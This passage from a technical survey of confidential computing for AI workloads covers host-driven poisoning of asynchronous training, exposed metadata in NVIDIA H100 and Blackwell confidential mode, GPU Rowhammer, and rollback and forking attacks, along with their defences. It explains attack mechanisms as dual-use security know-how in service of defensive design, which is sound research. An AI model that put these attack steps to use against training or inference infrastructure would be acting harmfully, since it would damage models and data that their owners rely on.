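| 128 | 20% | 4 | 11.1%, 16.7% and 17.3% |
| 64 | 30% | 2 | 32.9%, 26.4% and 36.6% |
| 32 | 40% | 1 | 23.1%, 37.3% and 36.4% |

The attack on accuracy could make the trained model no more accurate than an untrained one, though this usually took several late updates. In every version of the attack, the model recovers if normal training continues, so the operating system releases the delayed workers last and ends them as soon as they have damaged the model.

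Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested the two halves of the attack separately. On an SGX machine, they confirmed that the operating system could find a biased batch, pause the worker and release it later, but the program they ran did not train a real model. They measured the damage in PyTorch outside SGX, where they had the workers apply the harmful updates directly. The full attack is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it. A customer who tested the finished model on each class would notice changes as large as those in the table.

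Making the workers wait for one another after each pass through the data would stop the two attacks that use an old learning rate. Keeping the learning rate on a central server would also stop them, since pausing that server pauses all the training. Neither measure stops the attack that uses stale weights. Methods designed to tolerate a few faulty workers don't solve the problem either, because the operating system can delay every worker.

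In fully synchronous training, all workers start each step from the same weights, and the program waits for every gradient before it updates them. A delayed worker therefore holds up the whole job but cannot apply an old gradient to newer weights. If the program skips slow workers to save time, the host can choose whose examples to leave out by delaying those workers.

Developers usually pretrain large language models synchronously, so these attacks do not carry over directly to pretraining. They may be more relevant to reinforcement learning, where some systems let workers generate training examples with slightly outdated weights while training continues. No published work appears to have extended *Game of Threads* to such systems or to current GPU clusters. Research on poisoning asynchronous training has mostly considered participants who send bad data or updates, rather than a host that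 manipulates the timing of honest workers.

A designer who needs asynchronous training can limit the risk by labelling each gradient with the version of the weights used to compute it. The program that applies the updates should reject gradients older than a set limit and use the current learning rate, not the rate from when the worker started. The limit has to be strict because the stale-weights attack relies on many updates that are each only moderately old.

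## Protecting commands and data between the processor and the accelerator

A guest can lose control of a job it sends to the GPU, even if its memory is intact and its clock is correct, because every weight, prompt and command must cross shared memory and a PCIe link that the host controls. NVIDIA's confidential mode, introduced with the H100, is meant to prevent this.

### How the H100 protects a session

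NVIDIA has published little about the design, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from open-source drivers, patents and intercepted traffic. The setup has four parts:

- Firmware. The NVIDIA driver in the guest places the GPU's firmware in unprotected memory, where the host could alter it. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece before running it.
- Shared secret. The driver exchanges keys with the GPU System Processor (GSP), the controller that manages the GPU. They use SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices, and end up with the same master secret.
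- Session keys. Both sides derive 44 keys from that secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP, and six protect traffic to SEC2, a processor designed for confidential computing. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move bulk data. Each engine has separate keys for each direction, and for the guest's kernel and its ordinary programs.
- Firewall. The GPU blocks the host from most of its control registers and from the compute protected region, which makes up most of its memory.

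The copy engines handle the GPU's side of the encryption as data moves between the staging buffer and the protected region. A GPU program that has accessed the protected region cannot then write outside it, which prevents the program from leaking plaintext into memory the host can read.

Data inside the protected region of GPU memory is plaintext. Gu and colleagues, who examined the mechanism, describe a firewall around unencrypted memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the memory as encrypted, but they took NVIDIA's security guarantees as given and measured only performance. The difference matters for physical attacks and memory faults because a firewall controls access to the memory but does not detect a changed bit.

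Each copy-engine channel keeps a counter for each direction to stop the host from replaying old messages. Both ends advance the counter after every message and use its value in the encryption. If the host delivers message 7 again when message 12 is due, the GPU checks it against the counter value for 12, and the check fails, so the GPU rejects it. The same happens if the host withholds message 12 and delivers 13. The host can still block the channel, but it cannot replay or drop a batch of training data without being detected.

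Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by reading the entire 16 MB window through which the host reaches the GPU's registers, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of about 4.2 million reads returned a nonzero value. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error, but 1,042 locations still returned a nonzero value.

Those 1,042 locations may be harmless, since the host needs to read some registers to manage the GPU. But NVIDIA has not published what most of them do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain. In their scan, a zero can mean either a hidden register or an unused address. They also only read the registers, so the scan does not show which ones the host can write to.

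### Six routes between the guest and the GPU

Data and commands reach the GPU by several routes. NVIDIA built these at different times and had to adapt each one for confidential mode. Gu and colleagues studied the routes by assigning a single H100 to an SEV-SNP guest. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, replaced the guest's encryption library with a version that recorded each call, and examined the shared memory from the hypervisor.

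| Route | What it carries | Protection | What the host can see or change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP commands | Setup and resource management | Encrypted contents | Queue positions, message headers and a table of addresses | Seen in a memory dump; tampering argued but not tried |
| GSP memory transfers | Blocks of data that the driver reads or writes | Encryption | Timing that hints at the size of large transfers | Measured over 4,394 transfers |
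| Fault reports | Memory errors in GPU programs | Encryption | A register that shows when a new report arrives | Traced through the drivers |
| Unified memory | Moves of data between CPU and GPU memory | Signed setup commands, then encryption | The setup queue and its completion signals | Traced through the drivers; tampering argued |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to erase freed GPU memory | Signatures | The orders and their completion signals | Traced through the drivers; tampering argued |
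| CUDA | Weights, prompts, GPU programs and their settings | Partly known | Unknown | Closed source; inferred from keys and library calls |

The GSP command queue is the most worrying exposure that Gu and colleagues found. The driver puts encrypted commands into numbered slots in shared memory, and two unencrypted fields record which slot to write and which to read next. The host can see when commands are sent and can guess the type of some from their length. The researchers argue that the host could also, without decrypting anything, change the two fields to make the GPU reorder, repeat or skip commands.

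They do not report trying this. Each command also carries a sequence number and an authentication tag, and the result depends on how the GSP uses them. If the GSP rejects any command with an unexpected number, tampering only halts the job, which the host can do anyway. If it does not, the host could change what the GPU does using only genuine commands. A customer with valuable weights should ask NVIDIA whether the GSP rejects such commands, or commission a test.

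The severity of the problem also depends on which commands pass through the queue. Gu and colleagues found that, outside setup and cleanup, CUDA seldom involves the kernel driver, which is the only software that communicates with the GSP. If so, skipping a command would be more likely to disrupt the GPU's configuration than to omit a layer of the model. Asad and Grunseid, however, attribute the extra overhead of launching each GPU program to this same command channel. If they are right, skipping a command could omit part of the calculation. The two accounts conflict, and only NVIDIA has the source code that would show which is right.

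The queue that sets up unified memory has a similar weakness. The host could point SEC2 at a different list of commands, though SEC2 checks signatures and should refuse commands that the host wrote or altered. A signature alone does not prove that a command is recent, so a full test would also have to replay old signed commands.

The main risk in memory scrubbing is a false completion signal. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so it writes an unprotected value to report that it has erased a block of memory. If the host forged that value, the driver might treat the memory as erased before the GPU had erased it. The firewall would still prevent the host from reading the memory, but another program in the same guest might receive it with someone else's data still in it.

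The CUDA route carries most of what the customer wants to protect, but Gu and colleagues could inspect it less than any other route. Later measurements on Blackwell provide some of the missing evidence. Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to a guest and recorded 17,505 decryption calls that handled 8.44 GiB in total, enough to cover all the data. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, turned off the processor's main encryption instructions and saw transfer speed fall from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which also indicates that this route uses encryption. Neither result shows how CUDA protects smaller items, such as a program's arguments and launch settings.

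Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper records no response. They recommend encrypting the queue metadata as well as the contents, and hiding the differences in timing. NVIDIA's newer drivers have a separate encryption key for memory scrubbing, but it was unused when Gu and colleagues examined them. They suspect the key will eventually be used to hide the scrubbing commands.

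### Accelerators that follow a fixed program

A GPU needs so many protected commands because software on the CPU decides during the job what the GPU should do next. Graphcore's experimental ITX avoids most of these commands by fixing the data and control flow before the job starts.

The compiler for Graphcore's chip assigns every calculation to one of 1,472 small cores and schedules the transfers between them. It also decides when each core will request data from the host. The finished program contains all of these decisions, so the host only has to supply encrypted blocks when the chip asks for them. Vaswani and colleagues describe how the chip checks those blocks:

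1. The compiler divides each stream of code or data into blocks of at most 1 KB and gives every block a unique number, built from the stream's identity and the block's position.
2. The data's owner encrypts the blocks with these numbers, outside the host's reach.
3. During the job, a core requests a block. Encryption hardware between the PCIe link and the cores decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it.
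4. The core's program compares the block's number with the one it expects, and accepts the data only if they match.

If the host supplies an old block or swaps two current ones, the numbers do not match, and if it supplies nothing, the job stops. The host also has no command queue to rearrange. Once the chip enters its trusted mode, the host cannot change the chip's configuration or read its memory. Leaving that mode requires a reset that erases the memory.

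ITX's main advantage over NVIDIA's design is that an attacker who compromises the CPU's software does not gain control of the accelerator. ITX's hardware took up less than 1% of the chip, and in tests it added less than 5% overhead to standard training jobs. But those tests used a development board and training programs compiled in advance, which run on a fixed schedule. Such a schedule is less suited to serving a chatbot, where requests arrive unpredictably and vary in length.

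TNPU, a research design that Lee, Kim and colleagues published in 2022, uses the same regularity to guarantee memory freshness with less overhead. It is for neural processing units (NPUs), chips that run only neural networks. A hash tree that protects ordinary memory needs a counter for every 64-byte line because the processor cannot predict which line a program will use next. A neural network reads and writes large blocks of numbers in a known order, so TNPU's software can keep one version number per block instead of using a hash tree. That software therefore has to be in the trusted computing base.

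### Links between GPUs

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts them in confidential mode and lets several confidential guests share a server.

Yin and Wang of Phala, the company behind the dstack toolkit, tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs. NVIDIA's Fabric Manager, which runs on the host, divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and sets up the routes between them. Two confidential guests ran at the same time, and each saw only its own two GPUs. The two GPUs in a guest exchanged data at 510 GB/s. The researchers did not get as far as running GPU programs on groups of four or eight.

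They also identify a gap in attestation. A guest can check its own GPUs and whether the connections between them are healthy, but it cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager set up its group or the routing tables that direct its traffic. Because the traffic is encrypted, a false route should give the host only ciphertext, but neither Yin and Wang nor Asad and Grunseid tested whether NVLink's encryption also detects messages that the host replays or drops. Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in its own attested guest and signing the routing tables. Until NVIDIA offers something similar, a specification for a multi-GPU job on Blackwell should list Fabric Manager as host software on which the job depends, though a job that fits on one GPU avoids the problem.

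Large training clusters normally let network cards read and write GPU memory directly to move data between servers. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from the GPU to its guest, across the network to another guest, and then to the second GPU. They did not measure the effect on performance, and their single-server results are weak evidence of how a training run across hundreds of servers would perform.

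### Giving the GPU access to private memory

Trusted I/O would remove the staging buffer and with it much of the exposed metadata. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Gu and colleagues explain how both admit a device:

1. The host starts the process by asking a security manager inside the device for evidence of its identity and firmware.
2. A trusted component on the CPU side checks the evidence and passes it to the guest.
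3. The guest decides whether to accept the device.
4. The device can then read and write the guest's private memory directly, over a PCIe link that encrypts both data and control traffic. The IOMMU keeps out any device that the guest has not accepted.

The main security benefit is that the link encrypts everything. With a staging buffer, NVIDIA's programmers have to decide separately for each route which fields to protect, and they can easily miss some, as the unencrypted queue positions show.

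In return, the guest has to trust the GPU more. Today, a GPU with a flaw in its firmware can expose only the data the guest has sent it. With Trusted I/O, such a GPU could read private memory the guest never meant to share, perhaps including keys to other files. A careful design would therefore give the GPU access only to the pages it needs.

In mid-2026, two teams (Yin and Wang, and Asad and Grunseid) still used staging buffers with Blackwell GPUs and described direct access as a future improvement. Neither team tested the generation after Blackwell, so their results cannot confirm NVIDIA's claims about its Vera Rubin racks.

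### What the protection costs

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The overhead comes from moving data and commands in and out of the GPU, so it varies greatly between jobs and even between settings of the same program.

| Study | Job | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference with modified software | 1 B200 | About 1% |
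| Asad and Grunseid | Inference with modified software, long answers | 4 or 8 B200s | 1.5% or about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Inference with standard software | 1 B200 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 24% |
| Yin and Wang | Inference at a low, fixed request rate | 1 B300 | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | Inference at full load, default settings | 1 B300 | 13–28% |

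Both teams work for companies in the confidential computing business, and Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. But the two teams' findings broadly agree, and both published unflattering figures. Chrapek and colleagues earlier found a loss of 4–8% on the H100, which falls between the extremes.

Asad and Grunseid trace much of the slowdown in confidential mode to launching GPU programs. Each launch took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it. vLLM, a popular inference program, made about 185 launches for each step of text generation, so the extra time of roughly 12 microseconds per launch added about 2.3 milliseconds per step. This matches the increase they measured, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step. In a synthetic test, recording a whole step in advance and launching it all at once cut the penalty from 141% to 4%.

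Yin and Wang found a different bottleneck in the same program, vLLM. Inference software usually copies data to and from the GPU while it prepares the next step. In confidential mode, the copies run one at a time, and the program has to wait for each one to finish. One type of small copy became 44 times slower and accounted for almost the entire slowdown in the job they profiled. Turning off vLLM's overlap feature, which is a single setting, recovered 57% of the lost speed. The two explanations are compatible because the teams used different models and configurations.

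Moving large files is also slower. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the standard software, but 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang spread the transfer over several parallel sessions. Restoring a conversation's saved working memory from the CPU more than doubled the wait for the first word of a reply. An operator can avoid much of this delay by keeping the model and the saved memory on the GPU.

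Training is harder to speed up because GPUs have to exchange results at every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which came out before measurements of Blackwell's link encryption were available, studied training on four GPUs where every exchange had to be encrypted and checked. It reported that each step took eight times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. Asad and Grunseid's figures of 13% and 24% suggest that building encryption into the links greatly reduces the slowdown, though the two studies used different models and divided the work differently.

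Asad and Grunseid report a training overhead of 10–13% in their summary, which leaves out their own 24% result for 8-bit numbers. They also report a 10% loss in group communication speed between GPUs, but the drops they list, from 185 to 156 GB/s and from 149 to 130 GB/s, are 16% and 13%. A buyer should measure the actual job with confidential mode on and off, using the software version intended for production, because the choice of software can matter more than the choice of GPU.

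### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks change data in memory without writing to it. A program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electric charge leaks from the rows next to them, and some bits flip. An attacker could use this to damage a model's weights or change the tables that determine which memory a program may access.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest published attack on GPUs. The attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, from the RTX A4000 to the A6000. Earlier GPU attacks produced at most 758.

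The usual defence against Rowhammer is error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the GPU repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. In a July 2025 notice quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA cited research showing that ECC mitigated the problem. Lin and colleagues got around ECC in two ways. When three bits flipped in one block, the GPU treated them as a single error, changed the wrong bit and kept running. When two bits flipped, the GPU detected the error, but programs ran for about 10 milliseconds before it stopped them, long enough to use the corrupted data. With ECC on, the researchers used both methods on an A6000 to gain root access to the host, though the second also required the IOMMU to be off.

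Nobody has shown that this works on a data-centre GPU in confidential mode. The A6000 is from the Ampere generation, which predates confidential mode. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 also use a different type of memory, HBM, in the same package as the processor. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A30, an older card with HBM, and *GPUHammer* (2025) found none on an A100. Neither study tested a Hopper GPU or a data-centre Blackwell GPU.

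GPUThor requires the attacker to run a program on the target GPU. A hostile host should not be able to do that while the GPU belongs to a confidential guest, because the host does not have the session keys. The more realistic attacker is someone whose code runs inside the guest, such as a data owner who supplies a custom GPU program for use with another company's model.

These are reasons to think the risk is low, but they do not rule it out. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes an earlier attack, says NVIDIA's notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell may be affected. Researchers may have found no flips only because they have not yet found the right access pattern, as was the case with ECC-protected cards until 2026. One Blackwell workstation-class card, the RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition, supports confidential mode and uses GDDR7, a successor to the memory that GPUThor attacked. If bits did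 flip, confidential mode would add no protection beyond ECC, because its firewall does not check the data.

Trusted I/O could make such an attack more damaging. At present, even a GPU with corrupted memory tables cannot reach the guest's private memory. Once the guest grants the GPU direct access, a few flipped bits might let a malicious GPU program read whatever the guest has opened to the GPU.

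Customers can reduce the risk by keeping ECC on and not letting parties who distrust one another run code on the same GPU. They can also monitor the GPU's count of corrected errors, since hammering usually causes many of these before it produces a bit flip that an attacker can use. However, Lin and colleagues found that the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. If weights stay on the GPU for weeks, the guest can periodically hash them and compare the result with the hash it recorded at loading.

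## Preventing the restoration of old state and the running of duplicate copies

A guest loses everything in its memory when the host stops it. To resume training after a crash, or to keep count of a customer's questions, it has to save files on a disk that the host controls. The host can then restart the guest with old files, or run two copies of it at once.

### Why a restarted guest accepts an old file

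Suppose a guest saves one encrypted checkpoint on Monday and another on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the host restarts the guest from Monday's file. Like any replayed data, the file still decrypts and passes its integrity check. A date inside the file would not help, because the restarted guest cannot detect that a later file exists.

A running guest can keep a hash of its latest file in protected memory and reject any other version, but a restart erases the hash. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that a restarted program cannot distinguish a rollback attack from an ordinary crash. Attestation does not help, because the guest has the right software and the same launch measurement as before. The attack also requires no processor flaw or interposer, unlike attacks that leave stale data in running memory.

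The main defences differ in where they keep a record that survives the restart and that the host cannot turn back.

### Rollback and forking in AI jobs

A rollback returns a program to an earlier state, while forking connects different clients to different copies of it. If a TEE allows only one copy to run at a time, the host can still alternate between two copies by stopping the program and swapping its files. Brandenburger and colleagues note that this kind of forking always involves at least one rollback. If two copies can run at once, both can start from the latest file, so a check for old files at startup won't detect the fork.

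These attacks could affect an AI job in several ways:

- Old checkpoint. A developer learns that some patients never agreed to the use of their records, and retrains the model without them. The host restores a checkpoint from the original run.
- Reset query quota. A model's owner allows each customer 10,000 queries, to make it harder to copy the model by collecting its answers. The host restores the file in which the count was zero, and the customer gets another 10,000.
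- Withdrawn model version. The owner withdraws a version that gives dangerous medical advice, but the host loads the old weights, which still have a valid signature. If the guest consults a list of withdrawn versions, the host can supply last month's list. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves*, describe the same danger with web certificates, where a stale record can connect a user to an impersonator.
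- Two copies with different answers. An auditor's questions go to a copy of a lending model that has received this month's correction. Customers' applications go to a copy that has not. Both copies pass attestation.

### Counters in hardware and on a key server

A monotonic counter is a number that can go up but never down. If the guest can reach one that the host cannot reset or imitate, it can use it as follows:

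1. Before saving a checkpoint, the guest raises the counter from 41 to 42.
2. It includes the number 42 in the checkpoint, encrypts the file and writes it to disk.
3. After a restart, it decrypts the file it receives and compares the number inside with the counter. If they differ, it stops.

A crash between the first two steps leaves the counter at 42 while the newest file contains 41, so the guest rejects a valid file. Saving the file first avoids this, but the guest must then accept a file that is one step ahead of the counter. A host could collect several such files by repeatedly killing the guest at the right moment, then choose among them. According to Brandenburger and colleagues, the known remedies require either modified hardware or a program that gives the same output every time it repeats an operation.

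Hardware counters can also be slow and fragile. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) tested the counters Intel then provided for SGX. Incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory that stored it wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A program that saved its state every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in about three days. Removing a battery from the motherboard or reinstalling Intel's software deleted every counter, so a guest that finds no counter should stop instead of starting again from zero.

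A training run that saves a checkpoint every ten minutes would take 20 years to wear out such a counter. The counter's limits matter more for a quota that changes with every query. When Brandenburger and colleagues simulated a counter with a delay of 60 milliseconds, their server managed about 12 operations per second. A hardware counter also belongs to one machine, so a job cannot move to another server unless a trusted party transfers the counter's value.

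If two copies both save files, each will eventually detect the other because the counter will have advanced further than expected. An inference server that only answers questions may never save anything, in which case the counter does not reveal the second copy.

The model owner's key server already checks every guest before releasing the key to the weights, so it can also store the number of the latest checkpoint, refuse keys for withdrawn versions, and refuse to approve a second copy while the first is running. To detect when the first has stopped, the server can require each copy to renew its approval every hour. The guest must also request the key at every start, because if it keeps an encrypted copy of the key on disk, the host can restart it without the server detecting it.

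Brandenburger and colleagues object that an outside service adds delay and another point of failure. The delay hardly matters for a job that saves its state a few times an hour, and most customers with valuable weights already depend on a key server. This defence fails when an auditor is checking a developer who runs both the host and the key server.

### Counters kept by a group of machines

ROTE replaces the hardware counter with a group of machines that remember one another's numbers. It was designed for SGX programs, and each machine runs a small helper program in its own TEE. To save a new state:

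1. The helper raises its counter, signs the new number and sends it to the group.
2. Each machine records the number and sends back a signed copy.
3. Once enough copies have arrived, the helper returns each one to its sender. That machine confirms that it still holds the number, in case the host restarted it in the meantime.
4. After enough confirmations, the program accepts the new state as saved.

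After a restart, the helper asks the group for its number and rejects any older file.

The group needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines, where f is the number of machines whose TEE an attacker may have broken and u is the number that may be unreachable. To tolerate one of each, the group needs four machines, and three of them must confirm every update. Any three machines that answer later include at least two that confirmed the update. At most one of those two is compromised, so at least one supplies the correct number.

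An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, but much longer in groups spread over long distances. The numbers are stored in ordinary memory, which does not wear out.

Matetic and colleagues show that the only way to defeat ROTE is to reset every participating machine to its initial state. A customer would notice a training run starting again from nothing, but resetting a query quota restores the full quota, which is what the attacker wants. An operator that owns all the machines could do this, so the model's owner or another independent party should run some of them. Designers must also account for rollback of the group's own saved files. Chockler and Gotsman study how to build reliable storage from machines whose files can be rolled back.

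### History kept by the clients

Brandenburger and colleagues' own system, Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), needs no trusted counter because the clients remember what has happened:

1. The protected program numbers each request and hashes it together with the previous hash. The resulting hash chain depends on every request so far and on their order.
2. The program sends the client its answer with the new number and hash, and the client stores both.
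3. The client includes them in its next request. If they do not match the program's record of that client's last request, the program stops.

Suppose three hospitals share a model. Hospital A makes request 5, B makes request 6 and C makes request 7. The host then restores the state from just after request 6. If C returns and presents the number 7, the program has no record of that request, which exposes the rollback. If only A and B return, their numbers match the program's record and the rollback goes undetected.

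The host can therefore escape detection by never connecting C to the restored copy, perhaps by giving C its own copy. LCM guarantees that if the host separates two clients in this way and then lets them see each other's later requests, one of them will detect the attack. This property, called fork-linearizability, is the strongest guarantee available without a trusted counter or direct contact between the clients.

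Clients cannot reliably detect forking if they communicate only through the host and messages can take any length of time to arrive. C cannot tell a host that hides A and B from two hospitals that have been quiet all week. Each LCM reply states the latest request known to have reached a majority of the clients, which can hint at a fork. C might become suspicious because its requests would stop reaching a majority, but A and B would notice nothing because they form a majority of the three clients. To detect the fork reliably, the hospitals have to compare their histories over a channel that the host does not control.

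LCM therefore suits a small group of organisations that know one another. A member of the public who asks a chatbot one question has no history to compare. LCM also gives all its clients the same encryption key, so any client that intercepted another's messages could read them.

In tests, a small SGX-protected database using LCM and handling requests in batches ran at 72–98% of its speed without rollback protection. LCM added about 45 bytes to each request and each reply.

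### Replicated storage

Counters and client histories can expose an old checkpoint, but they cannot recover the newer one if the host has deleted it. Rollbaccine, built by Chu and colleagues, also keeps copies of the disk on other machines. It sits below the file system, so existing programs can use it without modification.

1. When a program in the guest writes to disk, Rollbaccine encrypts the data, numbers the write and keeps a hash of the data in protected memory.
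2. It sends the write to a backup, which is another confidential VM.
3. The program usually continues without waiting. If it has asked for a flush, meaning that the data must be safely stored before it goes on, Rollbaccine waits until the backup has received that write and all earlier ones.
4. After a restart, the guest fetches the hashes from the most up-to-date backup, checks its own disk against them and replaces any data that does not match.

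With f + 1 machines in total, Rollbaccine can recover from f failures or attacks. If the host attacks all the machines, the guest cannot recover, but it stops instead of continuing with old data.

The host could use recovery to fork a guest. It could pretend that the guest had crashed, wait for the customer to start a replacement, and then run both. Rollbaccine prevents this by giving every restarted guest a new identity and excluding the old one. It relies on a separate service, protected by TEEs, to record which guests are current. A customer should make sure that the host cannot roll back that service.

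Chu and colleagues tested Rollbaccine on SEV-SNP guests in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It added no more than 19% overhead in most of their tests. The exception was a simulated mail server that flushed its data after every four operations, which lost 71% of its throughput. Recovering a 600 GB disk took almost seven minutes, not counting the time to restart the machine.

None of these tests involved AI. A training checkpoint consists of a few very large writes and one flush, so waiting for confirmations should add little delay, but copying the data over the network could be slow. The test machines had 10-gigabit connections, over which a one-terabyte checkpoint would take at least 13 minutes to copy. A developer who mainly wants to detect old checkpoints could put only each file's hash and version number on the Rollbaccine disk and keep the weights on ordinary storage.

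Programs must also request a flush at the right time. If an inference server updates a query count but answers the query before flushing the new count, the host can crash the guest and erase the update without restoring an old disk. Rollbaccine treats this as an ordinary crash and does not prevent it.

### How rollback defeats differential privacy

Even if the host never sees any protected data, a rollback can seriously undermine differential privacy, which uses random noise to hide any one person's contribution. Under differential privacy, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. The data's owner sets a total privacy budget, each answer uses up some of it, and the program must refuse further questions when the budget runs out.

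Suppose a researcher asks how many patients in a database have a certain disease. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1, Laplace noise, a common choice, has a standard deviation of √2/0.1, or about 14. The host can help a dishonest researcher by restoring the full budget after each answer, which lets the researcher repeat the question. The program draws independent noise each time, so averaging N answers divides the standard deviation by √N, and 100 answers reduce it tenfold.

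The privacy guarantee weakens at the same time. Under basic composition, the epsilons of separate answers add up, so 100 answers with an epsilon of 0.1 each give a total of 10.

| Answers | Standard deviation of averaged noise | Total ε | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 1.4 | 10 | About 22,000 times |

Basic composition gives a worst-case limit on the total epsilon, and more careful accounting can sometimes give a lower total. But averaging the answers works regardless of how epsilon is calculated. After 10,000 answers, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.14, small enough to reveal whether the count includes one particular patient.

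*Elephants Do Not Forget* (Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this attack on a program in an SGX enclave. The program answered questions about the ages and incomes in 1,000 census records and kept its remaining privacy budget in an encrypted, authenticated file. Whenever the budget ran out, the researchers killed the program and restarted it with the original file. SGX did not detect the old file, and the researchers' estimates of the true counts improved as they repeated each question up to ten times. The paper also reviews nine existing differential privacy systems. Only one saved its budget to disk, and it had no protection against rollback.

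### Limiting the release of answers

Jin and colleagues' solution, ElephantDP, withholds each answer until the program has recorded the spending:

1. The program calculates the noisy answer and subtracts its epsilon from the budget.
2. It encrypts the question, answer and remaining budget, and saves them to disk with the next number in sequence.
3. It sends the number and a hash of the encrypted file to a trusted store, such as a group of machines like ROTE's. The store accepts them only if the number is exactly one higher than the last.
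4. If the store accepts, the program releases the answer. Otherwise it stops.

If two copies try to answer from the same budget, the store accepts only one. After a crash, the program sends the saved answer again because recalculating it would produce new noise. In tests, ElephantDP took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as an unprotected system and answered 15 to 160 questions per second.

Because the program calculates an answer before it saves anything, a host can time the calculation and kill the program before the save. The budget has not changed, so the host can repeat this as often as it likes. Jin and colleagues excluded side channels from their threat model, but for this reason they warned that calculating an answer must not have observable side effects.

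Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) show in *MammothDP* that running time can reveal far more than differential privacy allows. They studied a program that trains boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They trained 500 models on random sets of three records from a standard shellfish dataset, and did the same with one record added. Each model had 30,000 trees and a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.1.

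Comparing the training time with a threshold of 2.64 seconds was enough to detect the extra record 29% of the time, with false alarms in 0.2% of cases. At that false-alarm rate, someone who saw only the finished model could detect the record at most 0.22% of the time. The training time made detection about 130 times as likely as the guarantee permits.

This was an extreme case, because adding one record to three makes the dataset a third larger. With 100,000 records, ordinary variation would probably hide the difference in running time, but a host that can repeat the calculation without limit can average out that variation, just as it averaged out the noise.

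### Limiting the computation

MammothDP closes this opening by recording each training request before the work begins. Its trusted store is a TPM, a small security chip found on most servers. The TPM holds the latest value of a hash chain, which the program extends with each new set of training data:

new value = hash(old value, new data)

At the first start, every data owner sends the program some random bits. The program combines them into a seed, from which it will generate all its noise, and a password for the TPM. It encrypts and saves the seed, the password, the full budget and an initial chain value of zero, and also writes the zero to the TPM. Each training request then proceeds as follows:

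1. The program receives the data and loads its saved state. It stops if the chain value there differs from the one in the TPM.
2. It encrypts the new data and saves it to disk in case of a crash.
3. It extends the chain with the data and writes the new value to the TPM.
4. It trains the model and updates the budget.
5. It saves the model, budget and new chain value to disk.

If the host kills the program during training, the TPM already holds the new value, and the old state no longer matches it. To continue, the program must combine the old state with the saved data and check that the result equals the value in the TPM, so the host cannot switch to different data. The rerun uses the same seed, so it produces the same noise and the same model. The host could also delete every file to make the program start over with a full budget, but this fails if at least one data owner refuses to send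 random bits a second time.

The protection added about five seconds to each training request on servers with TDX and SEV-SNP, most of it spent communicating securely with the TPM. That delay is small for a training run but far too long for a chatbot that has to record every question.

Under this design, the host can still rerun the latest request many times to measure its duration more precisely. Kirschte and colleagues make these measurements useless by relying on a training program rewritten so that its running time does not depend on the values in the data. Their method also needs reruns to give identical results, but GPU training often varies between runs, so a GPU version would have to use slower, fully repeatable calculations.

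A more serious concern is that the host could run two copies at once. Kirschte and colleagues' security analysis covers old files and TPM tampering, but not this case. The program reads the TPM in one step and writes to it in another, so two copies could apparently both read the old value before either wrote a new one. They could then train on different data using the same budget and the same noise. ElephantDP avoids this because its store checks the old number and records the new one in a single operation.

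A specification should require a store that accepts only the next value in sequence, and should require the program to update that store before it starts the calculation. The same applies to query quotas, because if an inference server deducts a query only when it sends the answer, the host can run the model on the same prompt without limit and study every run.

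## Detecting data and work that the host reorders, repeats or leaves out

A training program can run exactly as written, on genuine hardware and with fresh memory, and still produce a bad model if the host gives it a misleading selection of examples. Suppose a hospital encrypts its records one by one and stores them on the host's disk. Each record has its own check value, so the check still passes if the host returns record 17 when the guest asks for record 18, or supplies the same record twice. The host can also report that a record no longer exists. If the training program skips records it cannot read, the run continues with only a warning in a log.

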